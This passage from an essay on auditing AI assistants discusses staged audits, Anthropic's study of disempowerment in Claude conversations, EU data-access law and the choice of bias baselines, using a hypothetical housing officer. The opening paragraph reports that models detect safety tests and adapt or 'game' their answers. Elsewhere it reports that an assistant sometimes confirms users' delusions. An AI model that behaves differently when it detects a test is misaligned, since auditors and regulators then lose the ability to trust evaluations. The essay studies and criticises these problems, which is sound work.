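Another weakness of staged audits is that models may detect them. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognize tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects signs of a test may give the answer the tester is likely to want. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months. More generally, the British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

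Almost anyone who saw the same repair request under twenty surnames in one inbox would suspect a test. An auditor could make the test less obvious by hiding one invented request among a morning's real mail. Ruth's employer would have to agree, and Ruth might spend time arranging a visit to a flat that doesn't exist.

A good test result is less convincing than a bad one when an assistant can detect that it is being tested. An assistant that ranks one surname below another despite detecting signs of a test probably does so in ordinary use too, but one that treats all the surnames equally may be doing so only because of those signs. Donated data and logs don't have this problem because they come from ordinary use, and the companies hold far more of both than anybody else.

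### What Anthropic found in its own records

Some companies publish studies of their own users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Most of the data and tools were Anthropic's, though some of the researchers worked elsewhere. The study looked for "disempowerment", which it defines as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's values.

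A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated this potential as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or a user handed over decisions in many parts of life. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting that they had sent a message Claude wrote.

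| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

(Two of the rates for severe potential come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the research. The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential, which is why its figure for actions can be higher.)

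These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

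In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, which is another reason for auditors not to rely on users' approval.

The grading is hard to evaluate from the researchers' accuracy figure. Opus 4.5 came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard when there are only four levels. A program that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

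When something is this rare, even a few false alarms can distort the estimate of how often it happens. A grader that wrongly marked one in 1,000 harmless conversations as severe would produce a rate of about 0.1% from false alarms alone, higher than the 0.076% the researchers report for beliefs. The first screening probably removed many false alarms. But the study's confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is enormous, and they don't account for grading errors.

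Other errors would make the rates too low. The screening missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their rates of actual harm are probably a lower bound. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many people would have formed the same false beliefs without Claude.

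Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the analysis on the same private conversations, and Anthropic's own model did the grading. But the researchers published the grading instructions, so another company could apply them to its own assistant. They also reported some unflattering results, including an apparent rise in disempowerment potential over the year, although they caution that the people who send in ratings may have changed.

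A study of conversations would miss most of what Ruth's assistant does. It ranks her mail without any conversation, so there is no transcript in which she could express regret. The company could count how often she opens messages from the bottom of the list, but that wouldn't show which ones she should have opened.

### Who has a legal right to look

Researchers need a right to a company's data if they don't want to rely on what the company says about itself. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by regulators request internal data to study "systemic risks", such as risks to public health or elections (Article 40(4)). It also lets other researchers obtain data that is already publicly accessible on the service (Article 40(12)). Both rights apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines (European Commission,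 2025).

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, calls a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, so as of December 2026 researchers can't yet use Article 40 to demand data about ChatGPT.

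The only other designated search engines are Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Google's AI Overviews are covered as part of its search engine, but Gemini, Muse and Siri AI are not on the list.

Even for ChatGPT, the extent of access is uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. The same question arises for dots, because an agent can sort someone's email without searching the web.

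Researchers have also waited a long time for data from services that were already covered. The detailed rules for Article 40(4) took effect in October 2025, twenty months late. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes a data request about Google that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch filed that week. The group wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. Google can count this directly, while outsiders have to recruit a panel.

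By May 2026, researchers had made almost 50 requests to various companies, but none had obtained any data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests submitted by the end of 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), an account of a rejected request, says researchers had once seen Article 40(4) as a "holy grail". But Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access to investigate AI Overviews.

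The European Commission has stronger powers of its own under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't depend on how many people use a service, so they apply to makers of models that Article 40 doesn't cover.

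But researchers can't use these powers themselves, and an evaluation of a model may not reveal how an assistant built on it behaves. The shopping audit found large differences between two ways of accessing the same company's AI, and Ruth's assistant adds its own instructions, memory and mail software to the model. If the Commission tested only the underlying model, it could easily miss a program that cuts off the end of long messages.

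For this problem, the housing association has better access to the data than any researcher. It already holds the tenants' messages, Ruth's replies and the dates of the repairs. If its contract also gave it access to the assistant's rankings, it could check without a regulator's help whether longer messages led to longer waits.

### Unbiased compared with what?

Before auditors can report a bias, they have to decide what an unbiased assistant would do. This is easy for surnames, since almost everyone agrees that a request from Mr Khan shouldn't rank lower than the same request from Mr Smith, but it is much harder for message length.

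Suppose the assistant puts 40% of long messages in the top half of the list. Three reasonable baselines could lead to different verdicts:

| Baseline | Long messages in the top half | Verdict on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 50% | It ranks long messages too low |
| Experienced officers' judgement | 35% | It ranks them slightly too high |
| Hazards that surveyors later found | 60% | It ranks them much too low |

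The third baseline depends on where the association sent surveyors, even though it looks the most objective. If officers have always neglected long messages, nobody will have found many of the hazards those messages described.

Comparing people with and without the assistant isn't neutral either. It can show that the assistant changed Ruth's decisions, but the change could be an improvement, since without the assistant she may skim long messages when she is tired. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared AI systems with one another and with themselves, so they didn't have to choose a correct answer. They could show that the advice varied, but not which phone anyone should have bought.

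Whoever hires the auditor can also influence the choice of baseline. ChatGPT will have to undergo independent audits every year, but Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that companies select the auditors themselves. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to choose a baseline close to what the company already does. A tenants' association that hired its own auditor might prefer the baseline that made the landlord look worst.

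Auditors can make such choices easier to challenge by publishing the baseline before they see the results, then reporting how their conclusion changes under other baselines. They could also give a rival auditor enough data to redo the calculation. Tenants should have a say in the baseline for repairs, because statistics can't settle whether a child's asthma should take priority over a broken boiler.

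Somebody also needs to record why the auditors chose one baseline over another, so that later researchers have records like the committee papers Bowker and Star used for their infrastructural inversion. If the housing association used its officers' judgement as the standard and nobody wrote down why, a later auditor could certify the assistant as unbiased without asking whether those officers had been fair to tenants who write long messages.
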